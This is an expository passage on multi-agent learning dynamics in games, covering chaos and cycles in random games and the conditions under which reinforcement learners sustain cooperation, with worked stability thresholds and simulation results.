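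No method of this kind is likely to work for every game. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that, for essentially any smooth dynamical system that stays within a bounded region, there is a two-player game in which the replicator dynamics follow that system to any chosen precision for any chosen finite length of time.

The construction first approximates the system's equations with polynomials and rewrites them as growth rates of competing species. It then introduces a new variable for each product of the old variables, which makes the growth rates linear. Equations in this form convert exactly into the replicator equation for a game. The two players have the same payoffs and start with the same policy, so one set of probabilities describes both.

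As an example, Andrade and colleagues used Edward Lorenz's equations, the three-variable system that made the "butterfly effect" famous. These equations are already polynomial, so they need no approximation. The resulting game has 11 actions per player, and learning in it reproduces Lorenz's chaotic attractor. The players' average regret still goes to zero.

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) proves that the replicator dynamics can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish, so none can determine, for every game and starting policy, whether the learners will ever reach a given set of policies.

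These theorems concern games built for the purpose, so they don't establish how often learning is chaotic in other games. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) approached that question in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* by drawing payoffs at random.

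## How common are cycles and chaos across games?

To find out how often learning fails to settle, researchers fill a game's payoff table with random numbers, keep the table fixed, and run a learning rule from many starting policies. They record whether the learners settle, cycle or move chaotically, then repeat this with new tables. The results describe what is typical for a kind of game and may not hold for a particular one.

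### Drawing games at random

The payoffs usually come from a normal distribution. The main parameter is Γ, the correlation between two players' payoffs from the same outcome. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

Most of these studies use a simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted to people's choices in experiments. After each batch of rounds, the player updates its value for every action a:

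Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + r(a)

The agent then chooses by softmax with intensity of choice β. The parameter α is the rate of memory loss, so at α = 0.01 a payoff from 100 updates ago has 37% of its original weight. The rule adds the whole payoff r(a), whereas Q-learning adds only α times the payoff, so the values settle at r(a)/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts as the temperature T, and a longer memory means a lower temperature.

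### Cycles of best replies

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts games with two players and two actions each into three classes. In dominance-solvable games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other player does, which leaves a single equilibrium. Coordination games, such as the Stag Hunt, have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Discoordination games, such as Matching Pennies, have no equilibrium of this kind, and the players' best replies form a cycle.

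If payoffs are unrelated, we can find the share of each class by counting. Each player compares its two actions twice, once for each action of the other player. This gives 16 equally likely combinations of results, of which two are discoordination games and two are coordination games. Similar calculations give the shares for zero-sum and identical payoffs.

| Correlation Γ | Dominance-solvable | Coordination | Discoordination |
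|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Only the discoordination games produced limit cycles or chaos, and only when players reacted strongly enough to payoffs. Most random games of this size are therefore easy to learn.

Cycles become much more common as the number of actions grows. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied two players who take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. They either stop at a pure equilibrium or go round a cycle. When each player has 30 actions and the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no pure equilibrium. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle.

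These cycles also help predict what more realistic learners do. Suppose a game has one pure equilibrium and one cycle that uses two actions of each player. Pangallo and colleagues estimate that best-reply players will fail to settle from 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%, of starting points. They compared such estimates with simulations of six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 actions, using 100 starting points per game. The estimates accounted for more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. This figure comes from averages over games with the same set of cycles and equilibria, so the prediction for a single game is less reliable. The learners' paths didn't follow the cycles closely, and those that failed to settle were typically chaotic.

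The number of cycles depends on how the players' payoffs are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) proved in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that if each player has n actions, random games where both players get the same payoff have no cycles and about n/2 pure equilibria. Best-reply players with 50 actions each therefore always settle, but could do so at any of about 25 outcomes. Zero-sum games and games with unrelated payoffs both have about ½ ln n cycles, but large zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium where best-reply players could stop.

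### Two players with fifty actions

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) mapped the behaviour of experience-weighted learners with 50 actions each, giving a joint policy with 98 independent numbers. They varied the correlation between the players' payoffs from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated) and calculated Lyapunov exponents for at least ten payoff tables per setting. Learning usually settled when the correlation was near −1 and memory was short, and was usually chaotic when the correlation was near 0 and memory was long.

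This seems to contradict the counts of best-reply cycles, which suggest that zero-sum games are the hardest to learn. The size of the learning steps probably explains most of the difference. Galla and Farmer used a very low intensity of choice, β = 0.01, so their learners moved almost continuously. Leonardos and colleagues proved that in continuous time, any forgetting makes two players settle in a zero-sum game. Pangallo and colleagues set β to about 4.5 for games with 20 actions, which makes the steps much larger. Large steps push players away from the equilibrium, as they do in Matching Pennies.

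Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of the chaotic attractors, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. The dimension was highest at a correlation of about −0.6 with long memory, but they could not explain why. In one such game, the probability of an action sometimes fell as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rose again in a burst. Payoffs alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as prices do in financial markets.

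The dimension matters because an opponent who notices a cycle or low-dimensional chaos can predict the next moves and exploit them. Predicting high-dimensional chaos would take an unrealistic amount of data. Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos, but they tested only one family of rules. In the later comparison of six rules, the games each rule could settle in differed considerably, so one rule's failure to settle is only weak evidence that the others would fail too.

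### More players

A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, too many for most simulations. Sanders and colleagues therefore simulated small games, ranging from two players with 50 actions to five players with four, using 500 starting points per setting. For larger games, they calculated when a single stable fixed point would lose its stability if the number of actions were infinite. With p players and unrelated payoffs, this happens when α/β falls below

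√(e(p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The formula assumes that when everyone else chooses at random, the average payoffs of a player's actions have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is then about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. For any fixed amount of memory, learning in a typical game stops settling at a single fixed point once there are enough players.

Adding a third player also means that zero-sum payoffs no longer prevent chaos. In simulations with three or more players, zero-sum games were chaotic over a range of memory lengths. The payoffs of any two players needn't be opposed, because one player can absorb the others' combined gain or loss. The theorem by Leonardos and colleagues covers larger groups only if each connected pair plays a separate zero-sum game.

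The evidence for five players is weaker than for two. Five players with only four actions each settled more often than the calculation predicts. The maps that Sanders and colleagues published show only whether learners settled. They report that most of the learners that did not settle behaved chaotically, but they did not include the Lyapunov exponents.

### Many players with two actions

Learning can also fail when each player has a simple choice but many partners. *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2023) introduced the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game, named after a physical model of disordered magnets. Each player chooses one of two actions and uses it with everyone else. A random number A(i, j) is how much player i gains by matching player j's action instead of choosing the opposite one. If it is negative, player i prefers to differ from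 player j.

In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026), Γ is the correlation between A(i, j) and A(j, i). At Γ = 1, the two players in each pair either both want to match or both want to differ. At Γ = −1, one wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in Matching Pennies.

The condition for stability follows from what happens close to random choice. Let m(i) be the probability that player i chooses the first action minus the probability of the second. For small m, learning follows

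dm(i)/dt = Σ A(i, j) m(j) − 2(α/β) m(i), summing over all other players j.

The last term is forgetting, and the sum contains the players' influence on one another. If the values of A(i, j) for each player have a total variance of 1, this influence can amplify a pattern of deviations at a rate of up to 1 + Γ when there are many players. Random choice is therefore unstable if

α/β < (1 + Γ)/2

At Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In a simulation with 100 players, learning settled when α/β was 0.3 but continued to fluctuate at 0.1. At Γ = −1, the threshold is zero, which agrees with the theorem for pairs that play zero-sum games.

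Above the threshold, players settle into choosing at random and learn nothing useful. Below it, their behavior depends on how competitive the game is. Chan and Galla simulated 20 games from 40 starting points at each setting. When Γ was clearly positive, players settled, but the outcome depended on where they started. When Γ was negative, most games never settled.

When learning steps are small, competition therefore lowers the temperature below which players stop settling at a single fixed point. But below that temperature, it makes them more likely to keep moving instead of settling at one of many fixed points.

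The original game is also a special case because neither action is better in itself. When Chan and Galla gave each player a random bias towards one action, learning settled over a wider range of settings. Players with a strong bias choose the same action almost every time, so they hardly respond when others change theirs. Many real choices have such a bias, which is one reason to expect less chaos than the original game suggests.

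### When a long memory helps

In the studies of chaos above, a longer memory makes learning less stable. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the opposite, that a long memory helps players learn while overreaction to recent payoffs causes cycles or chaos. Their players average past payoffs, as Q-learners do, instead of adding them up. With averaging, reducing α makes the steps smaller and leaves the temperature at 1/β. When players add up payoffs, reducing α lowers the temperature instead. Pangallo and colleagues derived stability conditions for both versions in games with two actions. In Matching Pennies, the condition for averaging is the earlier one for softmax Q-learning, rewritten in terms of β:

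| How players combine payoffs | The equilibrium is stable if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding them up | β < 2√(2α − α²) | At β = 1, α must be above 0.13 |
| Averaging them | β < 2√(2/α − 1) | At β = 4, α must be below 0.4 |

Memory loss can also change the kind of instability. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added it to the game in which drivers choose between two routes. If x is the share of drivers on the first route, b its equilibrium value and a the strength of the drivers' reaction, the log-odds now follow

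L′ = (1 − α)L − a(x − b)

If b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), a strong enough reaction provably leads to a two-day cycle from almost every starting point. Outside this range, a strong enough reaction leads to chaos. With b = 0.4, drivers' behavior can become chaotic if α is 0 or 0.25, but at α = 0.5 the worst outcome is a two-day cycle.

To see why, suppose almost everyone takes the first route one day and almost no one takes it the next. The log-odds of taking it fall by 0.6a after the crowded day and rise by 0.4a after the empty one. Without memory loss, the rise is too small to undo the fall, so the drivers can't keep alternating. At α = 0.5, half of the log-odds disappear each day, and the rise is large enough to bring the drivers back to the first route.

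The drivers become easier to predict, but their costs aren't necessarily lower. At a = 35, every other day about 99% of them take the first route, and the average total cost is about twice the minimum. Memory loss also makes the equilibrium less stable. For b = 0.4 and α = 0.5, drivers stop settling at the equilibrium when a exceeds about 6.1, compared with 8.3 without memory loss.

### Are real games like random ones?

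Chan and Galla conclude that chaos is "not an exception, but rather the norm" in competitive games. They argue this mainly from the similar maps that appear in very different settings, from two players with many actions to many players with two actions each. The review *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) goes further and describes complex situations as generically unlearnable, so that people must accept solutions that are good enough.

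Experiments on human learning offer some support. Galla and Farmer report that they suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which could place people in or near the chaotic region. But the experiments used games with few actions, and the estimates varied widely between games. The ratio is also measured in units of payoff, so it can be compared between games only if their payoffs are on the same scale.

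Random payoff tables also leave out structure that many real games have. A shop that raises its price by a cent will usually earn almost the same profit, whereas in a random table the payoffs of neighbouring actions are unrelated. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game, everyone interacts with everyone else. Garnier-Brun and colleagues acknowledge that sparse connections would be more realistic, but they expect many of their conclusions to hold anyway.

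Even a little shared interest can make players much more likely to reach an equilibrium. Galla and Farmer studied only games where the correlation between players' payoffs was zero or negative, which they considered more realistic. Karelas and colleagues describe a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for two-player games in which each outcome has some fixed chance of paying both players the same. However small that chance is, best-reply players almost always reach a pure equilibrium if the game is large enough. When many players move in a random order, they usually find a pure equilibrium if one exists, but in large games they rarely do when they move in a fixed rotation.

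Pangallo and colleagues compare the problem with one in ecology, where Robert May showed in the 1970s that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they probably differ from typical random ones, and ecologists are still working out why. Real games may also differ from typical random ones, since people design many of them. Coordination games, potential games and several other classes that economists study have no best-reply cycles, although such games are rare among large random games in which the players' payoffs are unrelated or opposed.

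But this kind of structure prevents cycles and chaos only when learners adjust gradually or one at a time. The drivers in the two-route game can behave chaotically even though it is a potential game.

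## What decides whether learners end in cooperation or defection?

Learners may settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them, such as mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the donation game, a simple version of the dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. Whatever the partner does, an agent's payoff is c lower if it cooperates than if it defects, so under the replicator dynamics the log-odds of cooperating fall at a constant rate. The starting policy affects only how long cooperation takes to disappear. Cooperation can be stable only if defecting now lowers an agent's later payoffs.

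### When defection damages the environment

Geng and colleagues analysed a game with this property, using actor-critic learners without entropy regularisation. The game has a prosperous state and a degraded state, and in each one the agents play a donation game with the same cost c. The benefit is b₁ in the prosperous state and only b₂ in the degraded state. If both agents cooperate, the next state is prosperous. If either defects, the next state is degraded. With c = 1, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 2, an agent's payoffs are:

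| State | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Degraded | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

We again test a deterministic joint policy by comparing the long-run values of each agent's actions. Mutual defection is stable at every discount factor γ. If both agents always defect, an agent that cooperates once loses 1 and gains nothing in return, because its partner's defection keeps the environment degraded.

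Now suppose both agents cooperate in the prosperous state but defect in the degraded one. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 once, and then both agents defect in the degraded state forever and earn nothing. Cooperation is worth more if 3/(1 − γ) > 4, or γ > 0.25. For other payoffs, the condition is

γ > c/b₁

If both agents cooperate in both states, a defection has milder consequences. The defector saves 1 now. At the next step, mutual cooperation in the degraded state pays it 1 instead of 3, and the environment then recovers. Cooperating is better if 2γ > 1, or γ > 0.5. The same sum applies to an agent that defects in the degraded state, because it delays the recovery by one step. The general condition is

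γ > c/(b₁ − b₂)

This threshold depends on how bad the degraded state is. If b₂ rose from 2 to 3, full cooperation would be unstable at every discount factor, because degradation would hurt the agents too little.

### Reciprocity with and without memory

Geng and colleagues point out that cooperating only in the prosperous state resembles Grim Trigger, the strategy of Skyrms's conditional cooperator, which never cooperates again after its partner defects. Agents in the two-state game don't remember their partner's actions, but the degraded environment has the same effect as remembering a defection. The condition γ > c/b₁ also matches a rule from evolutionary biology for direct reciprocity, cooperation sustained by repeated meetings between the same individuals. The rule requires the probability of another meeting to exceed c/b. For learners, the discount factor γ takes the place of that probability.

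If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the environment's state only shows whether both agents cooperated at the last step. The threshold for the Grim Trigger outcome stays the same, but full cooperation is never stable. Learners can therefore sustain unconditional cooperation only if the states differ enough. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* notes a similar effect in evolutionary models, where a changing environment can favour cooperation even if each state on its own does not. Barfuss and colleagues found this effect in SARSA learners, which learned to cooperate in a two-state game at high discount factors but defected when they played either state's game alone.

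In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues instead gave two agents a memory of what both did in the previous round of a repeated donation game. If exploration is rare, only three strategies are stable when both agents use them: Always Defect, Grim Trigger, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. An agent using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates if both agents made the same choice last round, and defects if they made different ones. After a single defection, both agents defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains c and loses b − c a round later, so the strategy is stable if γ > c/(b − c). With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for Grim Trigger.

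Tit-for-Tat is never stable under these conditions. If the partner copies an agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b a round later, regardless of what happened before. The best response is therefore to always cooperate if γ > c/b and to always defect if γ < c/b, and neither strategy is Tit-for-Tat.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which pairs of Q-learners learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift on their own. They cooperated most when they valued future rewards and had a low learning rate, which preserves past experience. With a high learning rate, even agents that valued future rewards could end up defecting. The stability conditions don't include the learning rate, so they would not have predicted this by themselves.

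### Reputation and group size

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can use reputations. The September paper by Geng and colleagues considers a population in which cooperating gives an agent a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes that it is good. An agent that defects against a good partner saves c, but its next partner will notice its bad reputation with probability q and withhold b. Cooperating with good partners is therefore stable if

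γq > c/b

With b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.5, this requires γ > 0.5. If agents see fewer than a quarter of reputations, no discount factor is high enough. This result assumes that agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation, so they learn only how to treat other partners.

The simple reputation rule also has a flaw, because an agent that refuses to help a bad partner gets a bad reputation itself. Eight better rules, called the leading eight, let a good agent refuse a bad partner without losing its good reputation. If agents always see reputations and rarely explore, the cooperative strategies that go with these rules are stable when γ > c/b.

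Larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain. In a public goods game, each of k agents can pay c into a pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all k agents receive equal shares, whether or not they paid. Paying is a sacrifice if k is larger than r, because an agent gets back only r/k of its own contribution. Geng and colleagues gave this game a prosperous state with factor r₁ and a degraded state with a lower factor r₂. The probability of degradation equals the fraction of agents who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. As long as γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, full cooperation is stable if

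k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

With r₁ = 2.8, r₂ = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit on group size is about 4.4, so groups of at most four can sustain full cooperation. One defector in a group of k adds 1/k to the probability of degradation, so each agent loses less by defecting as the group grows. In simulations with 105 agents on a network, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

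### Which strategies survive exploration

These conditions assume that agents almost never explore. Geng and colleagues also derived exact conditions for Q-learners that pick an action at random with probability ε and otherwise choose the one they rate highest. With two actions and ε = 0.1, such an agent takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time. The table applies their formulas to the payoffs used above.

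| Strategy of both agents | Stable with almost no exploration | Stable at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger, repeated game | γ > 0.25 | 0.29 < γ < 0.93 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, repeated game | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.43 |
| Cooperate only in the prosperous state | γ > 0.25 | 0.28 < γ < 0.92 |
| Cooperate in both states | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.55 |

Exploration raises every threshold, and it also makes Grim Trigger unstable if agents are very patient. In the degraded state, a partner that normally defects will cooperate by accident 5% of the time. If the agent cooperates at the same step, the environment recovers and a long period of cooperation can follow. For a patient enough agent, this chance outweighs what it loses by cooperating, so it stops defecting in the degraded state.

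Always Defect remains stable in both games at ε = 0.1. But in simulations with γ = 0.999, agents that began by defecting learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the repeated game and full cooperation in the two-state game. Random errors from finite batches helped them escape defection.

### The starting policy

At γ = 0.9, the two-state game has three stable outcomes, so without such errors the starting policy determines which one the learners reach. If both agents start with the same policy, we can calculate the boundary between cooperation and defection in two simple cases.

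Suppose both agents always defect in the degraded state and cooperate with probability x in the prosperous state. They earn x(b₁ − c) per step on average while the environment is prosperous, and it stays prosperous with probability x². The prosperous state is therefore worth

V = x(b₁ − c)/(1 − γx²)

and the degraded state is worth nothing. Cooperating costs c, but with probability x the partner cooperates too and the environment stays prosperous. Cooperation therefore grows if γxV > c, which simplifies to

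x > √(c/(γb₁))

If the agents cooperate with the same probability x in both states, the prosperous state is worth x(b₁ − b₂) more than the degraded one, and the condition becomes

x > √(c/(γ(b₁ − b₂)))

For the example payoffs, agents need to start above these probabilities to end in cooperation:

| Discount factor γ | Agents that always defect in the degraded state | Agents that cooperate equally often in both states |
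|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

More patient agents can reach cooperation from less cooperative starts, but patience isn't always enough. Two agents that start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating in both states end in mutual defection at every discount factor γ. A softmax learner whose action values are all zero starts with this policy. Changing the payoffs can help, and with b₁ = 7 the same start leads to full cooperation if γ is above 0.8. Moderate exploration can also enlarge the set of starting policies that lead to cooperation.

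The influence of the starting policy is also visible in bifurcation diagrams, which show how long-run behaviour changes with a parameter. To draw one, researchers run the learning equations for many values of the parameter, discard the early part of each path and plot the policies that the learners visit afterwards. Barfuss and colleagues did this for different discount factors in their two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents do best by taking turns to exploit each other. They compared two starting policies:

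- Both agents cooperated with probability 0.5 in both states.
- One agent cooperated with probability 0.51 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2, and the other did the reverse.

At low γ, both starts led to full defection. Above a critical γ, the uneven start led to turn-taking or something close to it, but the even start never came near it.

The even start is a special case because the game and the learning rule treat both agents alike. Two agents with identical policies make identical updates and stay identical forever, so they can't learn to take turns, which requires them to behave differently. Barfuss and colleagues also found a positive Lyapunov exponent for the even start at exactly the values of γ where the uneven start led to taking turns. This suggests the even start leads to an unstable fixed point, which real learners would probably leave as soon as chance made their policies differ.

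### The Ecological Public Good

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) proposed a public goods game with a collapsing environment to study cooperation on climate change. The online tutorial *Multi-stability* includes a two-agent version called the Ecological Public Good. A cooperator contributes 5, and contributions are multiplied by 1.2 before the agents share them. As in the earlier example of an environment that can collapse, two cooperators get 1 each and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3. The cooperator then loses 2, and two defectors get 0.

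Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the probability that the environment collapses at that step. As before, each agent gets −5 per step in the degraded state, and the chance of recovery is 1%. But here the agents already get −5 at the step when the environment collapses.

An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The average is 2.2, which is 1.2 more than it gets from cooperating. But after a collapse, it gets −5 instead of 1 at every step until recovery. With discount factor γ, this future loss is 6γ/(1 − 0.99γ), and the defector has a 10% chance of causing it. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if γ is above about 0.67, compared with 0.78 in the earlier example, where a collapse hurt the defector only from the next step.

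If both agents defect, the probability of collapse is 20% per step. An agent that switches to cooperation loses 1.3 at that step on average, but halves this probability. Above a γ of about 0.91, the delay is worth the cost and mutual defection becomes unstable. The game therefore has three regimes:

| Discount factor γ | Stable outcomes | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Defection | Tragedy of the commons |
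| 0.67 to 0.91 | Cooperation and defection | Coordination game |
| Above 0.91 | Cooperation | Comedy of the commons |

In Geng's two-state game, a single defector is enough to degrade the environment. A lone cooperator therefore can't prevent the damage, so patience can't make defection unstable. In the Ecological Public Good, however, a lone cooperator still reduces the risk of degradation.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* reports the same sequence of regimes when collapse is severe enough and far enough in the future. It also identifies conditions under which even strong concern for the future doesn't turn tragedy into comedy. Fast recovery prevents the change in the two-agent version. If the environment always recovered after one step, a collapse would reduce later payoffs by only 6, and a 10% risk of that loss would not outweigh an immediate gain of 1.2. According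 to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the study also used actor-critic learning equations, so it covered learners as well as equilibria.

The study found that in large groups, the loss each agent must face from a collapse before the game changes from one regime to another is proportional to the size of the group. Divided by the number of agents, this loss approaches a value that doesn't depend on the growth factor for contributions. This is probably because each agent has less influence on the risk of collapse in a larger group, so the collapse has to be worse to deter it from defecting. Its share of the return on its own contribution also shrinks towards zero, so the growth factor hardly affects its decision.

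### Measuring a basin of attraction

The tutorial uses γ = 0.75, where cooperation and defection are both stable, and locates the boundary between their basins. The first agent started by cooperating with probability 0.95 in the prosperous state, while the second agent's starting probability varied. Both ended up defecting if the second agent started at 0.1647584, and cooperating if it started at 0.1647587. About 84% of the second agent's possible starting probabilities therefore lead to cooperation. In Barfuss's earlier example, which used different settings, the boundary was near 0.19.

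Of the tutorial's 300 runs, 162 (54%) ended in cooperation. That percentage doesn't estimate the basin's size, because the tutorial started most runs near the boundary to locate it precisely.

Researchers estimate the size of a basin by drawing starting policies at random from the full range, running the learning equations from each one and counting how many reach each outcome. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the basin of all-stag takes up about 16% of the square. With 1,000 random starts, an estimate would fall within about 2.3 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. This margin depends on the number of runs, not the number of agents, so the method still works when the space has too many dimensions to plot. However, the runs have to be long because learners that start near a boundary are slow to settle.

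Another method traces the boundary directly by running the learning equations backwards. In reverse, a saddle attracts learners from either side of the boundary and repels them along it, so a path that starts near the saddle follows the boundary outwards. In the tutorial, two identical agents run backwards from a cooperation probability of 0.5 came to rest at the saddle, where both cooperate about 61.5% of the time in the prosperous state.

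A basin's size equals the probability of reaching its outcome only if learners are equally likely to start anywhere. In Geng's two-state game at γ = 0.9, some random starts lead to cooperation. But if a designer starts every pair of learners at 0.5 in both states, they all end in defection under the learning equations.

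## Does the cooperation that learners reach last?

An agent can settle into cooperation before it has learned what defection is worth. In a game where cooperation isn't stable, it may then cooperate for a very long time before it stops.

### Two million steps of cooperation

Goll and colleagues found an extreme case in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Two softmax Q-learners play the game repeatedly at temperature T = 1, learning rate α = 0.01 and discount factor γ = 0.8. They have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't punish a defection.

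In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost every time and kept this up for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed. After another long plateau, during which one agent nearly always defected, the agents' cooperation probabilities began to swing up and down and never stopped. The batch equations predict instead that both agents reach a cooperation probability of 0.23 within a few hundred steps and stay there.

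The two million steps were metastable, meaning that the behaviour lasted very long without being a true long-run state. The reason is that an ordinary Q-learner revises only the value of the action it has just taken. Goll and colleagues therefore multiply each average update by x(a), the probability that the agent takes action a:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α x(a) [r(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here r(a) is the action's average reward and max Q is the higher of the agent's two values. The batch equations leave out the factor x(a). When that factor is included, the value of an action that the agent has almost stopped taking hardly changes, however wrong that value is.

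During the plateau, each agent's value for cooperating climbs to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, the total discounted reward from lasting mutual cooperation. The correct value for defecting is higher, at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But the agent's estimate of it started near zero and received few updates before the agent stopped defecting.

Suppose the estimate has only reached 2.5. The agent then defects about once in 270,000 steps, since e^(−12.5) is about 0.000004. Each defection moves the estimate 1% of the way to 17, a rise of about 0.15, which makes the next defection about 16% more likely. The agent takes about two million steps to start defecting regularly. This wait grows almost exponentially with the gap between the two values, so it would be about ten times as long if the gap were 15 instead of 12.5.

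Such cooperators are easy to exploit. A newcomer that always defected would earn 5 per step for several hundred steps, until its partner's value for cooperating also fell close to 2.5.

### From plateau to swings

A second run shows how the swings begin. The agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, and all their values were close to zero. Defecting gives a higher reward, so both agents cooperated less and less. The probability that started at 0.48 fell slightly faster, and that agent soon hardly cooperated at all.

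Against this near-constant defector, its partner's values approach 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so the partner cooperates 27% of the time. The defector's correct values are then 10.4 for defecting and 9.1 for cooperating, and an agent with those values would cooperate about 22% of the time. But the defector updates its value for defecting at almost every step and its value for cooperating very rarely, so the second value stays far too low. This plateau lasted about 70,000 steps. Then the following happened:

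1. The defector's value for cooperating caught up, and the defector began to cooperate more.
2. This raised its partner's rewards from both actions. The partner was defecting more often than cooperating, so its value for defecting rose faster, and its cooperation dropped almost to zero.
3. The original defector now earned less from defecting. It updated that value often, so the value fell quickly, and its cooperation shot up.
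4. The agents had swapped roles, and the sequence repeated at a faster pace.

A high discount factor makes these swings larger. When the partner's cooperation rises from 0 to 27%, the correct value for defecting rises from 5 to 10.4, whereas at γ = 0 it would rise only from 1 to 2.1. The correct gap between the values for defecting and cooperating grows only from 1 to 1.27. The softmax rule depends only on this gap, so the part of the rise that both values share would have no effect if they moved together. Because the learned values move at different speeds, the shared rise temporarily creates a large false gap.

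### Where the fixed point loses stability

The new equation keeps the fixed point at 22.7% cooperation for every discount factor, but a high γ makes it unstable.

Suppose the first agent's value for defecting is slightly too high and the second agent's is too low by the same amount. For each unit of error, the second agent's probability of cooperating rises by 0.176, which adds 4 × 0.176 = 0.70 to the first agent's reward for defecting. The first agent defects 77% of the time, so this raises its value for defecting further, at a rate of 0.54α.

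Learning also pulls the value back. At γ = 0, the pull would be 0.77α. But the target for defecting includes γ times the agent's own value for defecting, so an error in the value also raises its target, and the pull is only 0.77(1 − γ)α. Corrections to the value for cooperating add damping of 0.35α. The eigenvalues for these opposite deviations form a complex pair, so the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries determines whether the deviations shrink. They do if

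0.54 < 0.35 + 0.77(1 − γ)

which holds for γ below about 0.75.

At this threshold, the system goes through a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, in which a fixed point of a step-by-step rule loses its stability and a cycle appears around it. Here, the limit cycle is stable, starts small and grows as γ rises. Just above the threshold, one lap takes about 3,300 steps. When γ exceeds about 0.95, the agents move directly away from the fixed point instead of spiralling.

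In the equations, identical agents still reach the fixed point when γ = 0.8, but starting from a cooperation probability of 0.9, this takes tens of millions of steps or more. Even the smallest difference between the agents leads them to the limit cycle instead, and chance soon creates such differences in real learners.

### What the older equations describe

The equation with selection and forgetting terms remains accurate for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, and the batch equations remain accurate for learners that use large batches. Both kinds of learner fully update every value, so in a one-state game the policy does not depend on the discount factor or the starting level of the values.

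Ordinary Q-learners are very sensitive to their starting values. When Goll and colleagues started the values around 25, the most an agent could earn in total, the cooperative plateau never appeared. With values this high, each action earns less than its estimate, so the agent keeps switching between actions and updating both values.

Kianercy and Galstyan's proof that softmax Q-learning always settles for two agents with two actions each therefore doesn't extend to ordinary Q-learners with a high discount factor, which can keep swinging even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The temperature guarantees of Hussain and colleagues and of Leonardos and colleagues don't automatically cover them either. If the agents ignore the future (γ = 0), ordinary Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma do reach the predicted fixed point, but by a different path. The replicator equation for Cross learning needs no correction,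 because its derivation already accounts for how often the agent takes each action.

In practice, frequency adjustment is also limited because the usual algorithm caps the correction to keep any single update from being too large. Once an action's probability falls below the cap, its value lags just as it would in an ordinary Q-learner.

### Cooperation held up by too little exploration

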